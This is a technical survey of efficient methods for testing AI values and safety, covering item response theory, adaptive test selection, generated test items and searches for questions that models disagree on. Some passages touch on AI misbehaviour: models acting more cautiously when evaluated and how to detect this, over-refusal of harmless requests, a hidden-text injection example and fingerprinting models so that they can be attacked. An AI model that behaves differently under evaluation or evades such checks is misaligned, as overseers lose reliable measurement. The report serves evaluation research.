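The test begins at position zero with an item of difficulty near zero. After each answer, the program finds the position that makes all the answers so far most probable, with the item parameters held fixed. A system that had passed every item would get an infinite estimate, so testers usually add a prior, often a standard normal distribution. With that prior and a discrimination of 1, passing an item of difficulty 0 moves the most probable position to 0.40, so the next item should have a difficulty of about 0.40. Passing that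 item moves the estimate to 0.74, and failing it moves the estimate back to 0.07.

The program chooses the next item by its Fisher information,

I = c²p(1 − p)

which measures how precisely an answer would locate the system near its current estimate. It does much the same job as expected information gain, but at a single point on the scale. At discrimination 1, this is the p(1 − p) described earlier, so it takes about five items that the system passes 95% of the time (0.0475 units each) to equal one well-matched item, which it passes half the time. Discrimination matters even more. Raising it from 1 to 2 increases the information in a well-matched item from 0.25 to 1.

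If a system's answers are independent given its position on the scale, the information from each item can be summed, and the standard error of the estimated position is 1 divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen well-matched items at discrimination 1 provide 4 units of information, which gives a standard error of 0.5. For the same precision, the tester would need 85 items at discrimination 1 that the system passes 95% of the time, but only four well-matched items at discrimination 2.

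Li and colleagues stop a test when the standard error falls below a threshold of 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3, and every test has between 30 and 500 items. They pick each item at random from the five most informative, so that the test doesn't rely too heavily on one type of question. In a pass-or-fail test, the tester could instead stop once the estimate is two standard errors from the pass mark. With a pass mark of 0, the 16 items are enough for a system at 1.2, but a system at 0.2 requires a standard error of 0.1, which takes 400 items of the same kind.

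### How many questions adaptive tests save

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, calibrated six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning on 102 language models, then used adaptive tests to follow six other models through training. To check the results, they measured how well a model's score on one benchmark predicted its rank on another that tests the same ability. With ten random items and ordinary accuracy scores, the predicted rank was off by 20.0 places on average. Scoring random items with item response theory reduced this to 14.1, and also choosing the items adaptively reduced it to 10.1. With 500 items, the three figures were 9.1, 8.4 and 8.3. More than half of the gain on the short test came from the scoring, and adaptive choice made almost no difference on the long one.

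Li and colleagues calibrated five benchmarks on more than 3,000 models. Their adaptive tests averaged 30 to 89 items, depending on the benchmark. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, 48 adaptively chosen items estimated a model's position on the scale with an average error of 0.064, compared with 0.103 for 100 random items.

But short tests can be less precise than their standard errors imply. On HellaSwag, a test of common sense, Li and colleagues stopped each test once the standard error reached 0.1, which took 41 items on average. If that standard error were accurate, the average error would be about 0.08, but the estimates differed from the full benchmark's by an average of 0.157.

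Adaptive selection shortens some safety benchmarks much more than others. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues, 2026) tested it on groups of ten models left out of the calibration. AIR-Bench has 5,694 adversarial prompts covering 314 risk categories. Six adaptively chosen items reproduced its full ranking with a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.73 for six random items. A fixed set of six items, chosen in advance for their Fisher information, reached 0.88 and would be easier to reuse. Random selection caught up at about 50 items.

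On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, random selection did as well as adaptive selection from the start. On the multiple-choice SafetyBench, random selection reached a correlation of 0.9 after about 556 items, while adaptive selection had reached only 0.82 after 3,000. Spagliardi and colleagues found that adaptive selection tends to help most when a few items discriminate much better than the rest, though this didn't explain every result.

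Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, found a similar pattern across eight safety benchmarks. On three of them, ten adaptively chosen items estimated the full score with 18–34% less error than ten random items. With 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight. Adaptive selection is therefore most useful for the small suites this report covers, but only if the tester can calibrate the items first. The AIR-Bench calibration data contained 467,000 answers, so the method is worthwhile only if she expects to test many more systems on the same pool.

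### Predicting difficulty from the text of a question

In *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) reduce the work of calibration by training a program to predict a question's difficulty from its wording. The program calculates difficulty as a weighted sum of the numbers a language model uses to represent the question, so it can estimate the difficulty of a new question before any system has answered it. Across 22 datasets, the predicted difficulties fit models' answers about as well as difficulties estimated in the usual way.

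In simulations, adaptive testing reached 95% reliability with 53% fewer questions than random testing on average, and up to 86% fewer. Reliability is the share of the variation in estimated positions that isn't due to measurement error. On AIR-Bench, with a bank of 5,236 questions, the adaptive test reached 95% after 31 queries. With a much smaller bank and the same query budget, it didn't reach 95% because it ran out of well-matched questions.

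The figure of 31 items looks too low for the simulation that Truong and colleagues describe. They used the Rasch model, in which an item provides at most 0.25 units of information, so 31 items provide at most 7.75. For simulated systems drawn from a standard normal distribution, that gives a reliability of about 89%, and reaching 95% would take about 76 items. The simulated systems may have been more spread out than described. The simulated answers also followed the Rasch model exactly, so the savings are likely to be smaller with real systems.

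Truong and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions of a requested difficulty. It drafts 64 questions and keeps the one whose predicted difficulty is closest to the target. They tested 1,000 of these questions, written in the style of AIR-Bench, on real models. For eight models left out of the calibration, the positions estimated from the new questions correlated at 0.81 with those from the original benchmark. That is good enough for extending a question bank, but a tester would want to check the new questions on real systems before basing a verdict on them.

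### GETA, a test that writes harder items as it goes

A fixed pool of questions also gets out of date. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Raising the Bar*, call this the evaluation chronoeffect. Successive versions of GPT appeared less and less toxic on the older RealToxicityPrompts dataset, while newer datasets still revealed much more harmful output. This happens because test items leak into training data and because of saturation, when systems improve until nearly all of them pass nearly everything. Adaptive selection delays saturation but doesn't prevent it. As Hofmann and colleagues point out, items that no calibration system passed all get the same maximum difficulty, so they can't separate systems that are better than every calibration system.

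Jiang and colleagues' method, GETA (generative evolving testing of values), writes new items during the test. It has three components:

- A value estimator, a neural network that estimates a system's position from its answers and the parameters of the items.
- An item estimator, another neural network, which estimates an item's difficulty and discrimination from the answers of all the systems.
- An item generator, a language model (LLaMA-3-8B) that writes an item to match a given difficulty and discrimination.

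Jiang and colleagues first trained all three together on 15,000 existing items about social bias, ethics and toxicity. Leaving out some detail, the training maximises

E[log p(answers | position, item parameters)] + E[log p(item text | item parameters)] − penalties

The first term is high when the two-parameter model explains the answers well, and the second is high when the generator could plausibly have written each item from its estimated parameters. The penalties keep the positions and parameters close to a standard normal distribution. Both terms use the same item parameters, so the estimates that best explain real answers also teach the generator what an item of a given difficulty looks like.

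The test starts with a few existing items and then runs for ten rounds. For each system, a round works as follows:

1. The value estimator updates the system's position, â.
2. GETA sets the target difficulty to b\* = â, where Fisher information is highest, and asks for a fairly high discrimination.
3. The generator writes 100 new items with parameters close to the target.
4. All the systems answer the items, and the item estimator works out how difficult they really were.
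5. The ten items closest to the target count towards the system's position. Items that missed it by more than 0.5 go into a training set for the generator, which gradually learns to write items harder than any in the original data.

GETA bases each system's result on about 150 items, but it has every system answer all the items it generates. With eight systems, ten rounds and 100 new items per system per round, that is 8,000 items. GETA is therefore useful for keeping a test difficult, but it does not reduce the work of running one.

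Jiang and colleagues tested eight models from around 2023, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. They compared GETA's results with public safety leaderboards, with unseen items from the same sources as the training data, and with unseen items from different sources. They rescaled the correlations to run from 0 to 1, so 0.5 means no correlation. On social bias, a static test scored 0.30, 0.55 and 0.49 on the three comparisons, and GETA scored 0.95, 0.97 and 0.84. They also removed parts of GETA to see which ones mattered:

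| Version | Leaderboards | Unseen items, same sources | Unseen items, different sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full GETA | 0.89 | 0.94 | 0.79 |
| Fixed pool instead of the generator | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| Standard estimation instead of the neural estimators | 0.43 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Neither part (an ordinary adaptive test) | 0.64 | 0.85 | 0.79 |

Most of GETA's advantage comes from its neural estimators. The generator helps a little on two comparisons and hurts a little on the third. Each correlation is based on only eight models, so one or two models could change it considerably.

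One disagreement between the methods does favour GETA. On social bias, the static test ranked LLaMA-2-7B last of the eight models and LLaMA-2-70B near the top, while GETA ranked the 7B model first. Jiang and colleagues examined the responses and found bias in 40% of the 7B model's and 81% of the 70B model's. The 70B model tended to obey prompts that asked it to choose between two biased options.

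A more difficult generated item is not clearly a better test of values. One item described a masked man who did not care who he was killing, and asked which virtue or vice this showed. GPT-3.5 answered "vice" three times and "malevolent" once, and its estimated position on the scale fell from 1.41 to 0.81. The item seems to test whether a model can name the expected vice, and GPT-3.5's answers don't suggest bad values. Testers who use generated items should read the ones that decide the result.

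### Whether values lie on one scale

The two-parameter model assumes that a single position explains all of a system's answers. If a test combines honesty and caution, for example, a system that is honest but reckless gets a middling position that describes neither trait. An adaptive test could make this worse, because it tends to select items with the highest discrimination, and those may all measure the same trait.

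The best evidence against a single scale of safety comes from Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, who collected answers from up to 192 models. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in the models' positions on the eight benchmarks. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness. Models that refused more harmful requests on HarmBench also tended to refuse more harmless requests on OR-Bench-Hard, so the ability to refuse harmful requests and the ability to answer harmless ones had correlations of around −0.7. Averaging the benchmarks therefore combines some scores that tend to fall as others rise.

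Even a single benchmark can mix several traits. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined the HarmBench answers of 81 models. They hid a fifth of the answers and compared how well different response models predicted them, using log-loss, where lower is better. The best model with one scale scored 0.322. A model with separate scales for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258. The copyright scale was the most distinct, probably because reproducing a protected text depends on having memorised it. Without the copyright items, two scales still predicted the answers better than one, but the gap was smaller (0.278 versus 0.293).

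Some results support using a single scale. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in refusals on MultiJail, a multilingual set of harmful prompts, though the evidence was borderline on a second dataset. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) suggests that one scale may be enough for language models' abilities because the models all learn mainly by predicting internet text. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results when they tried several scales. Truong and colleagues found that one position per model predicted answers well across all 22 datasets, but also that much of the predictive power came from the difficulty of the questions, which isn't evidence that the models differ in only one way.

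These findings are compatible if refusing plainly harmful requests is close to a single trait but "safety" covers several. A tester should therefore use a separate short scale for each trait she cares about. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built three fixed tests of 25 items, one for each of their factors. The tests reproduced the models' rankings with correlations of 0.94, 0.83 and 0.89, compared with 0.90, 0.67 and 0.87 for random items.

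A separate problem is that a scale can weight items without regard to the harm a failure would cause. *Position* (2025), which argues that evaluations need an explicit theory of capability, points out that two systems with equal accuracy can get different positions if they fail items with different discriminations. In the two-parameter model, passing an item with a discrimination of 2 counts twice as much as passing one with a discrimination of 1. Discrimination measures how well an item separates earlier systems, not how harmful a failure would be. Serious failures therefore need their own rule, such as an automatic fail, whatever the system's position.

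### Items that work differently for different developers

An item can also be harder for one developer's systems than for another's, even when the systems are at the same position on the scale. Psychometricians call this differential item functioning. Stewart and colleagues matched 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on overall refusal and found that 13 of HarmBench's 398 usable items still worked differently for the two groups. When they scored direct, contextual and copyright requests separately, only one of the 13 differences remained.

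Many of the apparent differences between developers may therefore have come from putting several traits on one scale. But the separate scores may also have hidden some real differences, because Stewart and colleagues calculated them from the same items. A tester comparing systems from several developers can run the same check on her own items, though with groups this small the check will detect only large differences.

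A calibration can carry over to a family of models it did not include. Li and colleagues calibrated a benchmark of science questions without any of the 321 Mixtral models, then tested those models. The average error in their positions was 0.091, compared with 0.084 for a random selection of models. Nobody has shown that this also works for values, which depend more on each developer's choices in training.

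### Items that repeat each other

The second main assumption is that a system's position on the scale accounts for all the correlation between its answers. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) notes that this assumption can be a problem for AI benchmarks. It is likely to fail for a values test that includes five versions of the same scenario about a payroll file. If the word "payroll" makes a system unusually careful, the system will do better on all five than its position predicts.

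The cost of this is easy to calculate if every item carries the same information. Take the part of each answer that the position doesn't predict, and let ρ be the average correlation between these parts for different items. The information in n items is then

nI / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.05, the 16 well-matched items carry 2.3 units instead of 4, and the standard error is 0.66 instead of 0.5. A hundred items carry 4.2 units, hardly more than 16 independent ones. The total never exceeds I/ρ, which is 5 units here, however many items the tester adds, so the standard error can't fall below 0.45.

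A program that ignores these correlations stops the test too early. The tester could measure them in the calibration data, but with 80 systems the sampling error in each correlation is about 0.11, more than twice the value of ρ in this example. It is safer to write varied items and either use only one version of each scenario per test or combine all the versions into a single score.

### Calibration on too few systems

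Human tests often use thousands of people for calibration, while a safety benchmark may have fewer than a hundred models, which makes its estimates of item discrimination less accurate. Adaptive selection makes these errors worse because it favors items with high estimated discrimination, and many of those estimates are too high.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues measured how much selecting items for high estimated discrimination inflates those estimates. They split their models into two halves and chose the 25 items that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, these items kept only 28% of their estimated discrimination on AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, and 38% on HarmBench. Since information depends on the square of discrimination, the AdvBench items provided only about 8% of the estimated information, and the true standard error was more than three times the reported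 one. Adding a prior that pulled extreme estimates towards typical values raised the retained discrimination to 68% on AdvBench and 76% on HarmBench.

The Rasch model avoids the problem because it doesn't estimate discrimination. Truong and colleagues found that more complex models did no better, probably because there were too few systems. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found clear differences in discrimination on all eight benchmarks. A tester with a few dozen calibration systems should probably use the Rasch model, and one with a couple of hundred can estimate discrimination with a strong prior. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) also supports checking that a fitting method can recover item parameters with the number of systems and items in use.

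Many of the systems in a calibration group are versions of one another, so 80 models provide less evidence than 80 unrelated ones would. The results also become less accurate as new models appear. When Li and colleagues calibrated the science benchmark on models released before May 2024 and tested later ones, the average error rose from 0.084 to 0.126.

### Systems that don't fit the scale

A scale describes how earlier systems differed. A system with a new kind of fault may still get a normal-looking position, so the tester needs to check whether its answers fit the scale. Person-fit statistics measure how improbable a set of answers is for a system at the estimated position. A system that fails easy items and passes hard ones fits poorly.

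Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on models they had told to be especially cautious during an evaluation. With the threshold set to flag 10% of ordinary models, the person-fit statistic flagged at least 80% of the models that changed their behaviour only on some items. It flagged only 35% of those that became more cautious on every item, because their answers looked like those of a stricter model. Comparing each model's position with an earlier measurement caught 84% of that second group. The models were following simple instructions, and a system trained to evade the check would probably be harder to catch.

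An adaptive test weakens this check. If the system has a 50% chance of passing every item, all patterns of answers are equally probable, so none looks suspicious. The tester should therefore add a few items that the system ought to find very easy or very hard. These items contribute little to the estimate of its position, but an unexpected answer to one suggests that the estimate may not mean much.

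## Searching for questions on which candidates disagree

Calibrating a scale requires answers from many earlier systems, and selecting by expected information gain works only if the pool already contains some revealing questions. If only five of the hundred hotel requests are revealing, the tester may do better to look for more like them. She can use adversarial query selection, which means searching a much larger pool for requests that the candidates answer differently, or having a program write requests and revise them until the candidates disagree.

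The tester wants a request that each assistant handles normally but differently. Attackers want something else, such as a line of text hidden in a hotel's description that could trick every assistant into booking the wrong room. This security flaw appears whatever the assistant is trying to achieve, so it doesn't help to tell the candidates apart.

*Controversial stimuli* (Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte, 2019) relates disagreement between models to adversarial examples in image recognition. An adversarial example is an image on which a model disagrees with an oracle that knows the correct label. If two models disagree about an image, at least one is wrong, so the image is an adversarial example for at least one of them. The reverse doesn't hold, because an image designed to fool one model may fool the other in the same way. Searching for disagreement doesn't require knowing the correct answers.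 The tester needs those only for the few questions she keeps, which saves a lot of work if people have to supply them.

### Committees, competitions and controversial images

Machine-learning researchers have used disagreement to choose questions since at least 1992, when Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky published query by committee. A learner draws several models at random from those that fit its data so far, and asks for the correct label of an example on which they disagree. *Committee-Based Sample Selection for Probabilistic Classifiers* (2011) measures the disagreement by vote entropy:

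D = −(1 / log k) Σ_c (V_c / k) log(V_c / k)

Here k is the number of committee members and V_c is the number that vote for answer c. D is 0 if all members agree and 1 if every member votes differently. A committee of candidate value functions works the same way. However, vote entropy, like uncertainty sampling, can favour useless questions, such as the choice between two identical rooms.

Wang and Simoncelli (2008), in *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition*, compared computer models of human perception, such as models that rate image quality. They generated pairs of images that one model rated as far apart as possible while the other model's rating stayed fixed, then reversed the roles. They judged a model better if people could more easily tell apart the pairs it rated differently. In the hotel example, one pair of rooms would pay the same commission but differ as much as possible in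 how well they suit the guest, and another pair would suit the guest equally but pay very different commissions.

Generating images is slow, so *I Am Going MAD* (2020) instead searched a large collection of unlabelled images for the ones that image classifiers disagreed on most. *Sample-Efficient Human Evaluation of Large Language Models via Maximum Discrepancy Competition* (2024) did the same with instructions for language models and asked people which response was better.

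Golan and colleagues generated their images, as Wang and Simoncelli had done, instead of searching a collection. They compared nine models that recognise handwritten digits, most of which agree on ordinary test images because they are nearly always right. For a pair of models A and B and a pair of digits, say 7 and 3, they scored an image by

min{p_A(7), p_B(3)}

where p_A(7) is the probability A gives to the image being a 7. If A is 90% sure of a 7 and B is 80% sure of a 3, the score is 0.8. Taking the smaller number means that both models have to be confident. Starting from random noise, a program adjusted the pixels to raise a version of this score, and Golan and colleagues kept images that reached at least 0.75. They showed 720 of these and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people. Any answer a person gave counted against at least one of the two models, since it couldn't match both.

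They would have preferred to choose images by expected information gain, but considered that impractical for complex neural networks without strong assumptions. This method is more practical for testing language models when a question has only two or three possible answers, because the tester can estimate the probability of each candidate's answers by asking it the question repeatedly.

### Reward models that prefer different answers

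Reward models are convenient candidates because each gives a response a number, so nobody has to infer what it prefers. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, compared ten of them. They rescaled each model's scores to run from 0 to 1, then searched for a prompt and two responses, a₁ and a₂, that maximised

|[s_A(a₁) − s_A(a₂)] − [s_B(a₁) − s_B(a₂)]|

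where s_A and s_B are the two models' scores. If A prefers the first response by 0.6 and B prefers the second by 0.5, the discrepancy is 1.1. Luo and colleagues took 1,000 prompts with five responses each and kept the ten largest discrepancies for each of the 45 pairs of models, giving 450 cases. A language model, Claude Sonnet 4, then decided which response was better.

The resulting ranking differed considerably from that of RewardBench 2, an established benchmark. The best model agreed with Claude on 91.6% of its cases, and the worst, which RewardBench 2 had rated much more highly, on 24.9%. These percentages depend on which models are compared. When two models prefer opposite responses, Claude agrees with exactly one of them, so the average must be about 50%, and across the ten models it is 49.9%. The worst model's score means that Claude usually chose the other response when that model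 disagreed strongly with one of the other nine, not that it is wrong three-quarters of the time in ordinary use. Adding an even worse model would raise its percentage. A disagreement search can therefore rank candidates, but it doesn't establish what score is good enough.

### AdAEM, a search that writes its own questions

A search through existing questions can find only what somebody has already written. Yao, Duan and colleagues (2026, a revised version of Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025) present AdAEM, a program that writes new ones. They argue that existing tests mostly measure common safety values, such as harmlessness, on which developers have trained their models to agree. Every model says yes when asked whether fairness is good, but models may give different reasons when asked whether employers should allow overwork. AdAEM writes questions that distinguish systems, whereas Jiang and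 colleagues designed GETA to write questions that match a system's level.

AdAEM describes values using Schwartz's theory from psychology, which has ten dimensions, including security, tradition, hedonism and self-direction. Let p_i(v | x) be the probability that model i expresses values v when it answers question x. AdAEM looks for the question that maximises

JSD[p₁(v | x), …, p_K(v | x)] + (β / K) Σ_i JS[p̂(v | x), p_i(v | x)]

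The first term is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much several probability distributions differ:

JSD = H(Σ α_i p_i) − Σ α_i H(p_i)

H is entropy, and α_i is the weight given to model i. This is the formula for expected information gain, with the models in place of the candidates and α in place of the prior. If one of two equally weighted models expresses security 90% of the time and the other 10%, the divergence is 0.53 bits. If both express it half the time, the divergence is zero, so random variation doesn't count as disagreement.

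The second term deals with loaded questions. A question about reckless reformers destroying our traditions, for example, could lead every model to talk about tradition, whatever its own priorities. The term rewards questions whose answers express values other than those in the question itself, which the formula represents as p̂(v | x). Duan and colleagues set the term's weight, β, to 1. However, a loaded question that every model rejects in the same way can score up to 1 bit on this term, even though it scores zero on the first. A tester who wants a short suite could therefore use both terms while writing questions and then rank the finished ones by the first term alone.

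No program can try every possible question, so AdAEM alternates between exploring topics and refining questions. Duan and colleagues started with 1,535 general questions from earlier datasets and ran 1,500 rounds:

1. AdAEM picks the topic with the highest value of Q + √(2 ln B / C). Q is the average score of the topic's questions so far, C is how often AdAEM has already chosen the topic, and B is the number of rounds. The second part is a bonus for neglected topics, which falls from 3.8 after one visit to 1.2 after ten.
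2. Language models write new questions on that topic.
3. Four relatively cheap models answer each question. AdAEM keeps answers that fit the question and clearly express a value, but differ from the other models' answers in both values and content.
4. AdAEM rewrites the question so that it leads more naturally to those answers, while making other models less likely to give the same ones. It repeats steps 3 and 4 until the score stops improving.
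5. Nine models, including the original four, answer the finished question, and the resulting score updates Q.

The run produced 12,310 questions. Several models presumably wrote questions in each round, since the stated three questions per round would give only 4,500. Many concern recent or regional disputes, such as protests in Germany against sending arms to Ukraine. Models with later training data wrote about later events, so rerunning AdAEM with new models should bring the questions up to date. Later rounds found more divisive questions on fewer topics, and Duan and colleagues warn that too many rounds may reduce diversity.

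They then used the questions to compare 16 models. A program extracted the reasons from each answer and marked which of the ten values they expressed, regardless of whether the model supported or opposed the proposal. TrueSkill, a ranking method developed for online games, converted these marks into each model's chance of beating the others on each value. A high score for tradition therefore means that a model expresses tradition more than the other models do, but it is little evidence of whether the model would put tradition above security in its decisions. An answer may also score on many values just because it is long and lists many reasons.

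### Whether AdAEM measures values

Duan and colleagues' best evidence comes from instructing the model o3-mini to favour a particular value. Its score for that value rose by 31%, scores for related values rose by 17%, and scores for opposing values fell by 58%. This pattern agrees with Schwartz's theory of which values should rise and fall together. The experiment shows that the measurement responds to a known change, but an instruction to emphasise tradition, for example, will also change a model's vocabulary, which is easier to detect than a change in what it would do.

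The scores were also fairly stable. When Duan and colleagues randomly divided the questions into five parts, the parts agreed well (Cronbach's α, a measure of consistency that is usually at most 1, was 0.90). But each part contained about 2,500 questions, so this result doesn't show that a suite of twenty would be as consistent. Social scientists rated Duan and colleagues' questions 6.7% more reasonable than general questions written by people, and 31.6% better at revealing differences in values.

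AdAEM also reports larger differences between four models than older questionnaires found, and calls it counterintuitive that a Chinese and an American model should value hedonism equally. This is weak evidence that the measurement is accurate. The method keeps questions because models differ on them, so it would find larger differences even if the models agreed in nearly all ordinary situations. The differences also depended on the subject. GLM-4, the Chinese model, gave security less weight in questions about technology than in questions about beliefs. For a small suite, a few of the highest-scoring questions on the topics that matter would probably be more useful than an average over thousands.

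### Conflicts between published principles

In AdAEM, models can disagree about anything that expresses a value. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, searched for disagreement to test a model specification, the document that sets out how a developer's models should behave. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had three language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, a manager wants a paragraph promising the board, without caveats, that a move to cloud computing will halve costs. Following the manager's instructions here conflicts with the interests of the business.

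The first drafts were often too mild to force a choice, so Zhang and colleagues added two versions of each request, in which the user clearly favoured one value or the other. After removing failed attempts, they had more than 410,000 requests, which they gave to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI.

Language models gave unreliable numbers when asked to score answers directly, so Zhang and colleagues had Claude 4 Opus first write a range of possible responses to each request, from strongly opposing a value (0) to strongly favouring it (6), and then match each real response to the closest one. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each of the two values and took the larger as the request's disagreement. They counted 1.5 or more as high, which is the standard deviation when six models score 3 and the other six score 6.

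This measure is good at finding even splits but poor at finding a single bad model. If eleven models score 0 and one scores 5, the standard deviation is only 1.4, so the request doesn't qualify, even though a tester looking for rare misconduct would want to keep it. Zhang and colleagues searched separately for outliers, meaning responses that differed strongly from those of at least nine of the other eleven models, and found clear cases of misaligned behaviour in all the developers' models.

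Many of the requests with high disagreement were near-duplicates. To choose a varied subset, Zhang and colleagues converted each request to an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and used a method called weighted k-center selection. The goal is a subset of fixed size whose closest two members are as far apart as possible, after multiplying distances by disagreement. A greedy version repeatedly adds the request with the greatest weighted distance from those already chosen. A request at a distance of 0.4 with a disagreement of 2.5 would score 1.0 and be chosen over one at 0.6 with a disagreement of 1.0. The greedy result is within a factor of two of the best possible. Zhang and colleagues preferred this method to facility location because it keeps unusual requests, while facility location favours typical ones, but k-center selection will also keep badly written requests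 if their wording makes them unusual.

Most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000 of about 300,000 distinct requests. To see whether these requests exposed problems in a specification, Zhang and colleagues checked the responses of five OpenAI models against the one OpenAI had published. Three language models judged the responses, and a response failed if a majority found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

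| 1,000 requests drawn from | At least one model fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|
| All requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The increase in the middle column is expected, because more varied responses are more likely to include a bad one. The last column is more informative, because if five models respond in different ways and all five fail, there may be no response that satisfies the specification. In one example, refusing a request broke the rule to assume that users have good intentions, and answering it broke a safety rule. In other cases, every response passed although some were clearly more useful. For example, when asked about homemade weapons for self-defence, all the models refused to explain how to build a gun, but only some suggested safe alternatives.

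A tester should therefore find out what her standard requires before adding a divisive question to a pass-or-fail suite. If the standard does not settle the question, asking it can still help identify which value function a system has, but failing a system for its answer would be arbitrary.

### Separating a value from its surface features

Two candidates can agree on every question in a suite because a value always appears together with something superficial. Suppose a patient always chooses doctors who explain her treatment options carefully, and by coincidence they are all family doctors. An assistant watching her could conclude either that she values careful explanations or that she likes family doctors. A choice between a specialist who explains carefully and a family doctor who doesn't would distinguish between these conclusions.

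*Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes a test built on this principle. The test combines 11 values, such as justice and avoiding harm, with 20 superficial preferences, such as for formal or informal language. A language model first sees 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always prefers the same combination, for example avoiding harm in formal language over justice in informal language. It then has to predict whether the user will choose avoiding harm in informal language or justice in formal language.

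They drew 50 combinations in each of eight settings, including healthcare and finance, and asked ten test questions for each combination and number of examples, for a total of 12,000 questions. Human raters had confirmed that the surface features seemed superficial, and they correctly distinguished features from values about 90% of the time for the features in the final set. The nine models chose by value at an average rate of 0.30, and every model was below 0.5, the rate expected from guessing. Larger models did slightly worse than smaller ones. Telling the models to follow the underlying value raised the rate somewhat, but not to 0.5.

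The examples fit both explanations equally well, so choosing the surface feature isn't a logical error, but it does show a strong tendency to read preferences superficially. The test also measures how models interpret a user, not what the models themselves value. A model could treat people well and still misjudge why this user prefers certain doctors.

The design is useful for any small suite. If the best room for the guest always has the longest description, an assistant that picks long descriptions will pass. The tester can catch this by giving the best room the shorter description in half of the requests. She doesn't need every combination of features. With four requests, she can arrange description length, position in the list and tone so that each favours the right room exactly twice. An assistant that chooses by any one of these features will fail two of the four.

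### Unclear questions and mistaken judges

A search for questions on which candidates disagree also finds questions that they interpret differently. The judges in Zhang and colleagues' experiment agreed with each other only 68% to 77% of the time, and their overall agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.42 on a scale where 1 is perfect. One response offered a home-school science course without evolution or climate change, as the parent had asked. One judge found nothing false in it, while another counted the omission as an inaccuracy. If judges can't agree on what a rule requires, two models with the same values might also apply it differently.

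Some of the resulting questions are unclear to people too. Some of Golan and colleagues' images were ambiguous to human viewers, and Luo and colleagues acknowledge that their judge may find neither response better. Their procedure still makes the judge choose, so its vote in an unclear case is nearly random. It is better to have several people answer each question independently, with "neither" and "unclear" among the options, and to drop a question from a pass-or-fail suite if they disagree about what the standard requires.

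*ASK-E* (Pratt, Park and colleagues, 2026) used a similar check for mathematics. Language models were asked to write a problem that exactly one of two other models could solve. A separate model solved each problem three times, and a problem counted only if all three answers matched. The best question-writing model succeeded only 44.9% of the time. Questions about values have no answer key, so a tester should expect to discard many drafts.

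Random variation can also look like disagreement. To build a test of introspection, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) had three models judge each dilemma five times, averaged the results and kept the 196 dilemmas with a Jensen–Shannon divergence above 0.2. If the judges chose option A with probabilities of 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2, the divergence would be 0.19 bits, just below the cutoff. Probabilities of 0.95, 0.9 and 0.1 would give 0.53 bits.

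Scoring errors matter most when real disagreement is rare. Suppose the candidates disagree on 200 of 10,000 drafts, and a judge model flags 90% of these but also 5% of the others. It flags 670 drafts, of which only 180, or 27%, are real disagreements. If a second judge with the same error rates rechecks the flagged drafts and its errors are independent, 87% of those that remain will be real. But language models often make the same mistakes, so the tester should read the final questions and answers herself, which is feasible for a suite of twenty.

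The judging rule also affects the measured failure rate. Among the requests on which OpenAI's models disagreed most, all five models failed on 9.7% by majority vote of the judges, but on 49.4% if one judge's objection was enough. Judging errors are harder to notice when the same model does several jobs. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o both wrote the questions and scored the answers. Its scores on a questionnaire had an average correlation of 0.87 with the models' own ratings, but this correlation is weaker support for its scores on 14,400 answers to concrete conflicts, which had no self-ratings for comparison.

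A program that optimises the question itself may produce odd wording. Many of the images that Golan and colleagues generated looked meaningless to people, yet pairs of models confidently classified them as different digits. For digit recognition, this was useful evidence against both models. But if two assistants respond differently to a strangely worded hotel request, they may differ only in how they parse bad English. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (2025) reports that changing how a tester asks can change a model's apparent values, and that these values correlate only weakly with the model's preferences about actions. The tester can rewrite each selected question in plain language two or three ways and keep it only if the candidates still disagree in the same way.

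### Differences that have nothing to do with values

Models may answer a clear question differently for reasons that don't matter. Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) show in *CAPTA* how easy it is to find such questions. They imagine a website operator who wants to know which language model is behind a visiting agent, perhaps to attack it, and who disguises the questions as a check for human visitors. Asked 20 times to pick a colour of the rainbow, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.7-Flash chose red every time, while GPT-5.6-Luna and Claude-Sonnet-5 always chose blue. Ten multiple-choice questions of this kind were enough to identify, with 99% accuracy, which of 25 models was answering.

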